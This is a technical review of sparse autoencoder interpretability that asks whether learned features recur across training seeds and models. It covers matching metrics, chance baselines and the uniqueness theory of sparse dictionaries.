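# Consistency of sparse autoencoder features across seeds and models as a test of identifiability

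## Sparse autoencoders, random seeds and the meaning of identifiability

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain how a neural network works from its internal computations. One of its methods is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that researchers train to break the activations of a larger one, usually a language model, into parts a person can understand. Activations are the numbers a layer produces for a given input, and each part is a direction in the space of those activations. Researchers often interpret these directions as the larger network's own features, such as "this text is in Arabic" or "this is a percent sign".

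Training an SAE starts from random weights, which are set by a number called the seed. A second run can use the same activations and differ only in its seed. If the activations determined the features, both runs should learn the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that SAEs with about 131,000 hidden units, trained on one layer of the language model Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their features across seeds. This result casts doubt on whether SAE features are identifiable, which in statistics means that the data and the model's assumptions leave only one solution.

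### Why single neurons are hard to read

A single neuron is sometimes the natural unit to study, but more often, at least in language models, one neuron responds to several unrelated things. Such neurons are usually called polysemantic. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. In the image classifier Inception v1, a single neuron responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars.

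One explanation is superposition, the idea that a network stores more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction across many neurons. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed this in networks small enough to inspect completely. They trained a network to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, with their directions forming a pentagon.

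Directions packed this tightly interfere, since activating one feature also slightly activates its neighbours. This does little harm when features are rare, because they are seldom active at the same time. Real networks also have far more than two dimensions. A space of $n$ dimensions holds only $n$ exactly perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with $n$. If large networks do use superposition, we can't interpret them neuron by neuron and have to find the directions some other way.

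### What a sparse autoencoder computes

An SAE is meant to undo the packing. It turns an activation vector $x$ with $d$ entries into a usually much longer vector $z$ with $n$ entries, nearly all of them zero, and rebuilds $x$ from the few nonzero ones. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on a layer of 512 neurons, with $n$ ranging from 512 to 131,072.

In the form that Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, use as their baseline, the encoder and decoder are

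$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{pre}}.$$

The encoder subtracts an offset $b_{\text{pre}}$, takes the dot product of the result with each row of $W_{\text{enc}}$, adds a bias, and sets every negative value to zero (the ReLU function). The decoder multiplies each surviving value $z_i$ by the matching column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, adds these up and puts the offset back. Training lowers the loss

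$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1 .$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the L1 penalty, which is the sum of all entries of $z$ times a constant $\lambda$ that the researcher has to tune. Larger activations increase the loss through this penalty, so training pushes most entries to zero. An SAE trained with this loss is called an L1 SAE, or in many papers a standard or vanilla SAE. The penalty also shrinks every positive activation, including those that must keep their full value for accurate reconstruction.

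The TopK SAE replaces the penalty with a count:

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}})\big), \qquad \mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 .$$

TopK keeps the $k$ largest values and sets the rest to zero. If four hidden units receive the values 3.1, 1.7, 0.2 and −0.4 and $k = 2$, TopK keeps 3.1 and 1.7, while a ReLU would also keep 0.2. Gao and colleagues found that TopK gives better reconstructions at equal sparsity, and they scaled it to 16 million hidden units on GPT-4 activations.

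The two forms also train differently. In a TopK SAE, each input updates the encoder and decoder vectors of only the $k$ units it activates, apart from any updates from auxiliary losses that revive inactive units. The random initial weights determine which units those are at first, so the seed can influence what each unit ends up specialising in.

### Latents and features

A latent is one hidden unit of an SAE. It has an encoder vector (its row of $W_{\text{enc}}$), which governs when it fires, and a decoder vector (its column of $W_{\text{dec}}$), which is what it adds to the reconstruction. Together, the decoder vectors form the SAE's dictionary. A feature is the property or direction in the network that a latent may stand for. Paulo and Belrose distinguish the two terms, but much of the literature does not. For example, *Llama Scope* (2024), which describes a large set of SAEs for Llama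 3.1 8B, calls the hidden units features. This looser usage obscures the fact that an SAE's designer chooses how many latents it has, while whether each latent corresponds to a feature is an empirical question.

Researchers have no settled definition of a feature. Elhage and colleagues consider three: any function of the input, any property of the input that humans can understand, and any property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. They lean towards the last, though they admit it is slightly circular. The word "reliably" implies a claim about repeated training. They also remark that features seem identifiable, in that "cat" and "car" are two features whereas "cat plus car" and "cat minus car" look like mixtures. This intuition has a precise mathematical counterpart.

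### Differences that do not count

The order of an SAE's latents is arbitrary, so a comparison of two SAEs has to ignore it. There is no reason to expect latent 12 in one run to correspond to latent 12 in another. Paulo and Belrose illustrate this with a "shuffled" SAE, made by permuting the rows of a trained encoder and permuting the columns of the decoder to match. The weights look quite different, but the function is exactly the same.

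Scale is a second freedom. In an L1 SAE, multiplying a latent's encoder vector and bias by a positive number $s$ and dividing its decoder vector by $s$ leaves its contribution to the reconstruction unchanged, because the latent fires $s$ times as strongly and writes a vector $1/s$ times as long. In a TopK SAE the freedom is not exact, since scaling one latent up changes its chances of being among the top $k$. Without a constraint on scale, training could also make the L1 penalty ineffective by shrinking all the activations towards zero and lengthening the decoder vectors to compensate. The standard remedy is to hold every decoder vector at length one, which leaves only direction to compare. The *Llama Scope* training procedure does this by resetting the lengths after each small batch of data.

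ReLU and TopK latents normally take only non-negative values, so a latent for one direction cannot also represent the opposite direction. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) points to evidence that trained dictionaries often contain separate latents for a vector and something close to its negative. Formal definitions of identifiability still tend to ignore sign flips, a convention from older methods in which coefficients can be negative.

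### A problem with a unique answer and one without

The older methods include independent component analysis, which assumes that the observed data are a linear mixture of hidden independent sources, $X = AZ$. In *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis*, Forré (2026) states the identifiability question as how much of the mixing matrix $A$ and the distribution of the sources $Z$ can be determined from the distribution of $X$. Reordering or rescaling the sources leaves $X$ unchanged if the columns of $A$ change to match, so the remaining question is whether the distribution of $X$ determines everything else.

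Suppose first that two sources, "cat" and "car", are independent and normally distributed (Gaussian), with mean zero and equal variance. Plotted against each other, they form a round cloud whose density depends only on distance from the centre. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives the new coordinates $(\text{cat}+\text{car})/\sqrt{2}$ and $(\text{cat}-\text{car})/\sqrt{2}$, which are also independent and Gaussian, with the same variance. The same is true for a rotation by any other angle. Every choice of axes therefore predicts exactly the same data, so we could not identify the original axes even from an infinite sample.

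Now suppose each source is zero 90% of the time, independently of the other. Then 81% of the points sit at the origin, 18% lie on one of the two axes, and 1% lie off both. The data form a cross whose arms mark the directions of the sources. In axes turned by 45 degrees, a point at $(1, 0)$ becomes roughly $(0.71, 0.71)$, which raises the number of active coordinates from one to two and the total absolute activation from 1 to 1.41. Any method that rewards sparsity will therefore score the turned axes worse. The order, sign and scale of the sources remain arbitrary.

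*Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (2023) explains that independent sources can be recovered when their distributions are non-Gaussian, and sparse sources are strongly non-Gaussian. The problem is harder for SAEs, which have more directions than dimensions and whose features are surely not independent. Uniqueness theorems exist for some such cases, under conditions that real SAEs may or may not meet.

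*Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) counts two SAE dictionaries $A$ and $A'$ as equivalent when $A' = APD$, where $P$ is a permutation and $D$ is a diagonal matrix that rescales columns and may flip their signs. Under a stricter definition from Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, an SAE is nearly identifiable if, given unlimited data, two independent trainings yield dictionaries that match up to order and sign within a small tolerance, and matching latent activations on almost every input.

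The second condition does not follow from the first. Suppose a dictionary in the plane contains $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and the diagonal $(0.71, 0.71)$. The point $(1,1)$ is both the sum of the first two vectors and 1.41 times the third. A TopK SAE with $k = 2$ could reconstruct the point exactly either way, so two runs might share a dictionary and still activate different latents.

### What agreement between runs can establish

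*Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes statistical identifiability, which means getting the same answer every time, from structural identifiability, which means getting the right answer. Retraining tests only statistical identifiability. Testing structural identifiability requires knowing the true features, which nobody does for a language model.

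A method can give the same result every time and still be wrong. Smith (2024), in *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, imagines a network that represents coloured shapes using six directions, one for each of three colours and three shapes. An SAE with spare latents might learn the nine combinations (red circle, red square and so on) instead of the six directions, and it could learn the same nine on every seed.

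Disagreement between runs is better evidence than agreement, but it also needs careful interpretation. Two different dictionaries cannot both be the complete list of a network's features, but both could be incomplete lists if the network has more features than the SAE has latents. The formal definitions of identifiability also concern the best possible solutions on unlimited data, whereas a real training run stops somewhere short of the best. If two runs differ, the problem may have many equally good solutions, or it may have one that training failed to reach. This distinction hardly matters to someone who wants to rely on a particular latent, but anyone claiming that no unique solution exists has to rule out the second possibility.

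### The hope under test

Interest in a definite list of features comes largely from AI safety. Elhage and colleagues wanted to "identify and enumerate over all features" in a model. With a complete list, researchers could check claims about every feature, such as the claim that no feature related to deception takes part in a certain kind of computation. *Interpretability Dreams* (Olah, 2023) connected the same idea to claims such as "a model will never lie", but called it vague and highly speculative. Bricken and colleagues, whose SAE results raised many people's expectations, were agnostic about whether models are really composed of features or features are a convenient description after the fact.

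Smith, who worked on interpretability at Google DeepMind, distinguished a weak claim, that networks represent many things as linear directions, from a strong claim, that networks contain nothing else. If the strong claim were true and each direction also had a single meaning a person could understand, a long enough list of directions would describe the model completely. Smith considered the weak claim well supported but thought the strong one was probably false, partly because a network may be able to do something, such as choose a legal chess move, without any direction that represents the rule. In a later review of the post, Smith said that "is wrong" would have made a better title and that the strong view had become much less common. Smith also commented under the original post that stronger versions of the claim seem to predict that a wide, well-tuned SAE should converge on a set of true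 features.

That prediction makes the choice of seed informative, because the more familiar signs of success are weak evidence on this point. An SAE can reconstruct activations well without finding any structure. Gao and colleagues observe that an infinitely wide SAE with one active latent per input could rebuild every activation perfectly and be "completely structure-less". Readable latents are not enough either, since *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) cites work in which automatic labelling produced plausible explanations even in random settings. Whether a latent returns under a new seed, by contrast, can be checked without judging whether it makes sense. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review from November 2026, treats it as an open question whether dictionary learning recovers the true features, "if such features exist", or only one of many possible decompositions.

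### Three kinds of comparison

Researchers compare SAEs in three settings, and results from one do not carry over to another.

The cleanest comparison is to retrain only the SAE, keeping the network and its activations fixed. This measures cross-seed consistency and is the direct test of identifiability. Studies differ slightly in what they vary with the seed. Paulo and Belrose changed the initial weights and kept the data in the same order, while other studies let the order vary too.

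A second option is to retrain the network with the same architecture and data but new random initial weights, then fit an SAE to each copy, whose activations will now differ. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating all the hidden activations of their simplest toy model and adjusting the weights to match leaves its behaviour unchanged, so two copies of a network may hold the same features in different coordinates. Researchers then can't compare decoder vectors directly, even where the features agree, and have to align the spaces or compare when latents fire.

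In the third setting, the networks differ in size, design or training data. Comparing them tests universality, the claim that different networks learn the same features. Universality could fail even if every network had its own definite list of features. In Olah's essay, universality is a separate hypothesis that determines how far work on understanding one model transfers to others.

Each network needs its own SAE, so some of the mismatch between two networks may come from the SAEs. Estimating how much requires a baseline from SAEs trained on the same network with different seeds. Using the same seed for every SAE can cause the opposite error, making features look more consistent than they are. Paulo and Belrose learned from the team behind Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, that all of its SAEs had started from the same seed. They suspect that an encouraging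 result on matching latents between adjacent layers of those models depended on the shared seed.

*PhysSAE* (2026) reports different results for the two settings. It studied physics-informed neural networks, which learn to solve differential equations. The study varied both kinds of seed and trained three SAEs on every copy of every network. Matched decoder vectors from different SAE seeds had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.35 (1 would mean identical directions), but the study's measure of causal localisation, computed with the SAEs, stayed stable when the networks were retrained.

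## How agreement between two dictionaries is measured

A result such as "30% shared" or "an average cosine of 0.35" depends on how researchers pair the latents of two SAEs and on what they then count. Most measures start from a matrix of cosine similarities between the decoder vectors of two SAEs trained on the same activations. The matrix has one row for each latent of the first SAE and one column for each latent of the second. If the decoder vectors $a_1, \dots, a_n$ and $b_1, \dots, b_n$ are scaled to length one, the cosine similarity of $a_i$ and $b_j$ is their dot product, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.

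### Nearest neighbours and one-to-one matching

The simplest measure takes the largest entry in each row and averages them. This is the mean maximum cosine similarity (MMCS):

$$\mathrm{MMCS} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_j \; a_i \cdot b_j .$$

Nothing here stops several latents from having the same nearest neighbour. The pairwise mean correlation coefficient (PW-MCC), which Song and colleagues propose, gives every latent a partner of its own:

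$$\text{PW-MCC} = \frac{1}{n}\,\max_{\pi}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lvert a_i \cdot b_{\pi(i)} \rvert ,$$

where $\pi$ ranges over all one-to-one pairings. The Hungarian algorithm finds the best pairing without trying them all. Because of the absolute value, two latents that point in exactly opposite directions count as a perfect match.

Suppose each SAE has three latents, with the cosines

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.95 & 0.20 & 0.10 \\ 0.80 & 0.60 & 0.15 \\ 0.05 & 0.30 & 0.40 \end{pmatrix}.$$

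The largest entries in the rows are 0.95, 0.80 and 0.40, so MMCS is 0.72, and two latents have a neighbour above 0.7. But $b_1$ is the nearest neighbour of both $a_1$ and $a_2$, and a one-to-one matching can pair it with only one of them. The matching with the highest total pairs $a_1$ with $b_1$, $a_2$ with $b_2$ and $a_3$ with $b_3$. Its average is 0.65, and only one pair is above 0.7. Any matching that pairs $a_2$ with $b_1$ averages at most 0.47.

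Both answers are valid. The second SAE does have a latent close to $a_2$, but it has only one latent where the first SAE has two. MMCS also depends on which SAE we start from. The column maxima are 0.95, 0.60 and 0.40, so MMCS in the other direction is 0.65 as well. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026) averages the two directions.

The time that one-to-one matching takes grows with the cube of $n$. Song and colleagues needed a few hours for a pair of SAEs with 65,536 latents. EleutherAI, the research group where Paulo and Belrose work, reported that a standard implementation took eight hours and more than 300 GB of memory at 131,000 latents.

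### Counting shared latents

Paulo and Belrose count shared latents instead of averaging cosines, and their rule is strict. They run the Hungarian algorithm once on the decoder vectors, giving a pairing $\pi_{\text{dec}}$, and once on the encoder vectors $e_i$ and $e'_j$ of the two SAEs, giving $\pi_{\text{enc}}$. A latent is shared only if both pairings choose the same partner and both cosines reach 0.7:

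$$\text{share} = \frac{1}{n}\,\#\Big\{ i : \pi_{\text{dec}}(i)=\pi_{\text{enc}}(i)=j,\;\; a_i \cdot b_j \ge 0.7,\;\; \cos(e_i, e'_j) \ge 0.7 \Big\}.$$

The two pairings can differ because the encoder and decoder start out as transposes of each other but drift apart during training.

EleutherAI chose 0.7 because it excludes over 99% of the latents whose two pairings disagree. In the SAEs behind that choice, cosines averaged 0.72 where the pairings agreed and 0.33 where they did not. There is also some evidence that latents with higher cosines are closer in meaning. Song and colleagues had a language model explain each latent in a matched pair and rate the similarity of the two explanations from 1 to 10. Pairs with cosines between 0.34 and 0.58 averaged 4.1, and pairs above 0.58 averaged 8.3. They sampled only 20 pairs per range, so the results support a threshold around 0.6 or 0.7 but don't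 establish an exact value.

The cosine threshold is needed even when the two pairings agree, because one-to-one matching gives every latent a partner, however poor the match. In the example above, $a_3$ gets $b_3$ at a cosine of 0.40, and the encoder matching could easily pick the same pair because no better partner is available. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) makes the general point that agreement between the two assignments identifies the best partner but does not show that the partner is close.

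### Reappearance over many seeds

The measures so far compare two SAEs. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* instead gives each latent its own score, the reappearance probability. The study picks one SAE as an anchor, trains $N$ others with different seeds, and counts how many of them contain a close neighbour of the latent:

$$\hat{p}_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\Big\{ \max_j \; a_i \cdot b^{(k)}_j \ge 0.7 \Big\}.$$

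Here $b^{(k)}_j$ is a decoder vector of the $k$-th other SAE, and the bracket equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. A latent is stable if $\hat{p}_i$ is at least 0.95 and unstable if it is at most 0.05. The main experiment used 95 comparison SAEs, so a stable latent had to reappear in at least 91 of them and an unstable one in at most 4. Latents in between belong to neither class, so the stable and unstable fractions don't add up to one. Raising the cosine threshold shrinks the stable class and enlarges the unstable one for every type of SAE in the study, but the ordering of the types stays the same.

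The same labels are less informative when there are few seeds. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) calls a latent stable if it has a match in every other SAE, using two others in the main experiments and four in a check. A latent that reappears in 80% of SAEs would pass 64% of the time with two others and 41% of the time with four. It would almost never pass a test that required 91 matches among 95 others.

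### How much the pairing rule matters

The two rules can give different results, as in the worked matrix, but on language models they mostly agree. Paulo and Belrose found that the fraction of shared latents was essentially unchanged when they replaced Hungarian matching with nearest neighbours. Most latents had the same cosine under both rules. Those with a higher cosine under nearest neighbours had moved to a neighbour that was already matched to another latent, as $a_2$ does in the example. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* reports an overlap of 0.978 between the sets of latents matched under the two rules (the number matched under both, divided by the number matched under either).

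Jedryszek and Crook found a case where the choice of rule changes the conclusion. They trained SAEs on images of handwritten digits and compared three seeds. In one configuration, 48% of latents had a decoder neighbour above 0.7, but only 1.7% passed the strict rule. Adding a penalty on the size of the weights changed these figures to 52% and 14%, so the penalty raised consistency eightfold under the strict rule but hardly changed it under the nearest-neighbour rule. Unlike the looser rule, the strict rule forbids latents from sharing a partner and also checks the encoders, and these figures don't show which requirement matters more. Paulo and Belrose's comparison suggests that sharing partners is rarely a big factor, so the encoder check is more likely to explain the gap between the rules, but their SAEs were much larger and trained on text.

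### Why 0.80 and 42% do not conflict

Song and colleagues report a PW-MCC of about 0.80 for TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M, a small language model. Paulo and Belrose report that only 42% of latents are shared on the same model. These figures can't be compared directly because the first is an average cosine similarity and the second is the fraction of latents that meet a similarity threshold.

A mean cosine of 0.80 and a 42% pass rate at a threshold of 0.7 can describe the same pair of dictionaries. This would happen if 42% of the matched feature pairs had a cosine of 0.95 and the other 58% had 0.69. If 80% of the pairs were identical and the rest perpendicular, the mean would also be 0.80, but 80% would pass, so the mean alone doesn't distinguish the two cases. In one pair of SAEs that Song and colleagues describe in more detail, 83% of the matched feature pairs had cosines above 0.58, while 8%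 were below 0.34.

The two studies also used different SAEs. Song and colleagues used 16,384 latents on the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output, and chose the training settings that gave the highest PW-MCC. Paulo and Belrose used 32,768 latents on the output of one component, the sixth feedforward block. Their average cosines were 0.72 and 0.33, so their overall mean was below 0.72, and some of the gap between the studies is probably real. The comparison is rough because their averages may include encoder cosines, which PW-MCC leaves out. The strict share can also change when the stated rule stays the same. EleutherAI's earlier post gave 53% for SAEs of the same size on the same component.

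### What chance alone would give

Two unrelated dictionaries still score above zero. Each latent is matched to the most similar of $n$ candidates, and with enough candidates, one will point in a somewhat similar direction by chance.

We can estimate how similar. In $d$ dimensions, the cosine between a fixed direction and a random one has mean 0 and standard deviation $1/\sqrt{d}$, and is close to normally distributed. The chance that it exceeds $t$ standard deviations falls off roughly as $e^{-t^2/2}$. Among $n$ random directions, the best one lies near the value of $t$ that we expect just one of them to exceed, so $n e^{-t^2/2} \approx 1$, which gives $t \approx \sqrt{2 \ln n}$. The best cosine is therefore about

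$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \ln n}{d}} .$$

For $n = 32{,}768$ and $d = 768$, this estimate gives 0.16, which is slightly high; a finer one gives 0.15. So an MMCS of 0.16 between SAEs of this size would be no evidence of agreement. Counts of shared latents need no such correction here, because random pairs essentially never reach a cosine similarity of 0.7, which is about 19 standard deviations from zero in 768 dimensions.

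Correcting for chance matters more in small spaces. In *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Liu studied a transformer trained on arithmetic modulo 113, whose activations have 128 dimensions. TopK SAEs reached an MMCS of 0.73, only 2.44 times the chance level of about 0.30. Liu derived a formula for chance from the exact distribution of the largest of many random cosines, and it came within 0.03% of simulated baselines. On the larger language model Pythia-410M, well-trained SAEs reached 4.3 to 4.7 times chance.

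But such multiples are hard to compare across models. When chance is 0.30, even identical dictionaries score only 3.3 times chance. A multiple of 4.5 is higher, but if chance is 0.15 it means a cosine of 0.68, which is lower than the 0.73 in Liu's small transformer. Reporting both the raw score and the chance level avoids this problem.

*Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility*, another workshop proposal, would make such a baseline routine. It would report every stability score next to the score that random dictionaries get on the same metric, since nearest-neighbour and one-to-one scores have different chance levels. In short training runs, decoder similarity was still within 1.5% of chance when reconstruction already seemed to have converged. The proposal also treats comparisons between seeds as dependent, because one unusual SAE among five affects four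 of the ten pairs.

A score far above chance can be misleading. When Liu reset inactive latents during training, MMCS jumped to 0.888 at epoch 10 and then fell below its level in runs without resetting. Liu attributes the spike to the training procedure rather than to learned structure.

### When latents fire

All the decoder measures compare what latents write and ignore when they write it. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, define a separate activation similarity,

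$$\rho_{ij} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[z_i z'_j]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[z_i^2]\;\mathbb{E}[z_j'^2]}},$$

where $z_i$ and $z'_j$ are the activations of the two latents and the averages run over inputs. They prove that neither similarity constrains the other, even if both SAEs reconstruct perfectly. Suppose two SAEs each have one latent for percent signs in financial text and another for percent signs in scientific text, and all four write the same direction. The financial latent of one and the scientific latent of the other have a decoder cosine of 1 and an activation similarity of 0. In the opposite case, two perpendicular directions always appear together in fixed proportion. A latent for one and a latent for the other then have a decoder cosine of 0 and an activation similarity of 1.

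Real SAEs show a milder version of the same gap. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) compared several architectures on CLIP, a model of images and text. For one of them, MP-SAE, matched decoder vectors had an average cosine of 0.69, while the activations of the same pairs had an average correlation of only 0.28. Pairing latents by how strongly they respond to each of 50,000 images, instead of by decoder vectors, raised the correlation only to 0.29 and lowered the cosine to 0.64. The ranking of architectures was the same under both pairings. (The study abbreviates its activation correlation as MCC, which is easy to confuse with the decoder score of Song and colleagues.)

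One-to-one matching has a further problem when one SAE splits what another keeps together. If a single percent-sign latent in one SAE corresponds to two in the other, one of the two must go without its natural partner. Suvorikova and colleagues handle this with optimal transport, a method for finding the cheapest way to move one set of weights onto another. They give each latent a weight equal to its share of the total squared activation, then look for a plan $P$, where $P_{ij}$ is the weight moved from latent $i$ to latent $j$. The amounts leaving and arriving must add up to the latents' weights. Moving weight between two latents costs $2(1-\rho_{ij})$ per unit, and the discrepancy between the dictionaries is the total

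$$D = \sum_{i,j} 2(1-\rho_{ij})\,P_{ij}.$$

The percent-sign latent's weight can now be split between its two counterparts. In SAEs for a small model trained on children's stories, one latent for "mom", "dad" and "my" had 98.75% of its weight assigned to a similar latent in another SAE, but this made up only 55% of the second latent's weight. Yes-or-no matching would not show the difference between these two percentages.

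The method involves some arbitrary choices. Suvorikova and colleagues add a term that favours spreading weight out, which makes the plan unique, but if this term is too strong, even comparing an SAE with itself gives a substantial discrepancy. The score also depends on the text. For the same five SAEs, the average discrepancy was 1.028 on stories about animals and 1.054 on stories about families. Decoder cosines do not depend on the text, which is an advantage for anyone who wants a single number per dictionary.

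*Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression* (Cao, Do and Thai, 2026) uses optimal transport to compare individual pairs of latents. It represents each latent as a cloud of the activation vectors on which it fires, weighted by how strongly it fires, and measures how far the points in one cloud must move to match the other. The paper uses this method to match latents across layers, where decoder cosines are less reliable. *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery* (2026) explains that a high cosine between latents in different layers doesn't show that they fire on the same tokens or that one affects the other.

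### What latents do downstream

Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested whether removing a latent has the same effect on a model as removing its match from an SAE trained with another seed. Using the image models DINOv2 and SigLIP, Li subtracted one latent's contribution at a given layer, ran the remaining layers, and recorded the change in the output. Li then repeated this with the latent's Hungarian match. A pair passed if the squared difference between the two changes was at most a quarter of the squared size of the first change.

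Between 12% and 70% of matched pairs passed, depending on the model, layer and SAE width. At layer 6 of DINOv2, 512 of the 2,560 pairs had both encoder and decoder cosines above 0.7, but 208 of them failed. Control pairs almost never passed. One control matched latents to those of SAEs trained on random Gaussian data with the same covariance as the real activations. This is a harder baseline than random directions because such SAEs still learn which directions vary most. Only 1 of its 5,120 pairs passed.

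Some algebra shows why a cosine of 0.7 is too low for this purpose. At the layer where the edit takes place, the same error measure equals

$$1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho,$$

where $c$ is the decoder cosine, $\rho$ is the activation similarity, and $r$ is the size of the second latent's activations relative to the first's. Suppose two latents fire in perfect proportion, so $\rho = 1$, but have a decoder cosine of 0.7. The error is smallest at $r = 0.7$, where it is still 0.51, twice the limit. To get below 0.25 at all, the product $c\rho$ must be at least 0.87. Later layers may shrink or magnify the difference, but in practice this error predicted the outcome of the full test for all but 23 to 34 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting.

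Cosines alone did nearly as well once Li set the thresholds high enough. A rule requiring a decoder cosine of at least 0.96 and an encoder cosine of at least 0.71 was wrong on 57 to 86 pairs per setting. So the usual threshold of 0.7 may be reasonable for checking whether a similar concept recurs, but it is far too lenient for treating two latents as interchangeable. Cosines can mislead even more between separately trained networks. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) found decoder matches with cosines above 0.5 for at least 98% of latents in networks that failed functional tests of equivalence.

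"Benchmarking cross-seed feature correspondence in sparse autoencoders", an anonymous submission to *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, uses downstream effects to evaluate matching methods. According to *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, the benchmark includes cosine and optimal-transport methods and tests whether matched latents have similar effects when removed and whether one can replace the other.

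### Whether the same subspace returns

Matching latents in pairs can also miss agreement between whole groups. For example, one SAE might have four perpendicular directions, while another has the directions $\tfrac12(1,1,1,1)$, $\tfrac12(1,1,-1,-1)$, $\tfrac12(1,-1,1,-1)$ and $\tfrac12(1,-1,-1,1)$, written in the coordinates of the first four. Every cosine between the two sets is 0.5 or −0.5, so no latent counts as shared at a threshold of 0.7, even though both sets span the same four-dimensional space.

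To detect this, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* takes a group of decoder vectors from one SAE, finds the $r$ perpendicular directions that capture most of their variation, and measures how much of the corresponding group in another SAE lies within those directions. This score also has to be compared with chance, because a random $r$-dimensional subspace captures $r/d$ of a group of vectors on average, where $d$ is the dimension of the activations. When $r = d$, any two dictionaries agree perfectly, so high overlap is informative only when $r$ is well below $d$.

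## What theory says about unique sparse dictionaries

Sparsity can make both an SAE's dictionary and its codes (the lists of latent activations for each input) unique, and mathematicians have worked out conditions under which it does. An SAE usually has far more latents than the activations have dimensions. Without a sparsity constraint, if a dictionary $A$ has $n$ vectors that span $d$ dimensions, with $n > d$, then every activation vector $x$ has infinitely many codes $z$ with $x = Az$. An SAE also has to learn the dictionary, which makes the problem harder.

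### The spark condition

Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, assume that every code is $k$-sparse, meaning that at most $k$ of its $n$ entries are nonzero. They also require that no two $k$-sparse codes produce the same activation vector:

$$Az = Az' \;\Rightarrow\; z = z' \qquad \text{for all } k\text{-sparse } z, z'.$$

The spark condition requires that no two different $k$-sparse codes produce the same point. The difference between two such codes has at most $2k$ nonzero entries, so the condition holds exactly when any $2k$ dictionary vectors are linearly independent. The dictionary $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$, $(0.71, 0.71)$ from the earlier example violates it at $k = 2$, because the point $(1,1)$ has two different 2-sparse codes. It satisfies the condition at $k = 1$, because no two of its vectors are parallel.

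The condition requires any $2k$ dictionary vectors to be linearly independent, so $d$ must be at least $2k$. When it is, a dictionary with random entries satisfies the condition with probability one, as Garfinkle and Hillar (2016) show in *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation of noisy signals*. For activations with 768 dimensions, as in Pythia-160M, this result covers any $k$ up to 384. Checking whether a particular dictionary satisfies the condition is NP-hard, so no known method does it quickly in general.

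### Why sparse data can determine a dictionary

Suppose first that $k = 1$. Each activation is then a multiple of one dictionary vector, so the data lie on $n$ lines through the origin. A second dictionary that explains each activation with one vector needs a vector along every line. If it has only $n$ vectors, it must be the original dictionary up to order and scale. The number of dimensions hardly matters, since even a plane can contain a thousand different lines through the origin.

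With $k = 2$, each data point lies on a plane spanned by two dictionary vectors. If there are enough points on each plane, any other dictionary that fits the data with $k = 2$ must also have two vectors that span it. The plane through $a_1$ and $a_2$ meets the plane through $a_1$ and $a_3$ along the line of $a_1$. The other dictionary must reproduce both planes and therefore their intersection, so it needs a vector along this line. Hillar and Sommer prove the general case in the same way, going from $k$-dimensional subspaces down to lines one dimension at a time.

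The support of a code is its set of active latents. There are $\binom{n}{k}$ possible supports of size $k$, each with its own subspace. Suppose we place $k\binom{n}{k}$ points on one subspace. The rival dictionary also has only $\binom{n}{k}$ supports, so by the pigeonhole principle at least $k$ of the points must share one. If the points are in general position, those $k$ points span the whole subspace, so the rival's $k$ vectors must span it too. Repeating this for every subspace takes $k\binom{n}{k}^2$ points.

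The theorem states that there are $N = k\binom{n}{k}^2$ codes $z_1, \dots, z_N$, all $k$-sparse, with the following property. Let $A$ satisfy the spark condition, and let $B$ be any dictionary of the same size that reproduces the data with $k$-sparse codes $w_i$, so that $Az_i = Bw_i$ for every $i$. Then

$$A = BPD \quad\text{and}\quad w_i = PDz_i ,$$

where $P$ reorders the latents and $D$ rescales them. Song and colleagues restate the theorem with the spark condition on both dictionaries, but the original needs it only for the one that generated the data.

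The round Gaussian cloud described earlier contains no such lines or planes, so every choice of axes fits it equally well. Variational disentanglement has a similar problem, and an impossibility theorem rules out a unique answer without further assumptions. Sparsity is the kind of assumption that can make the answer unique.

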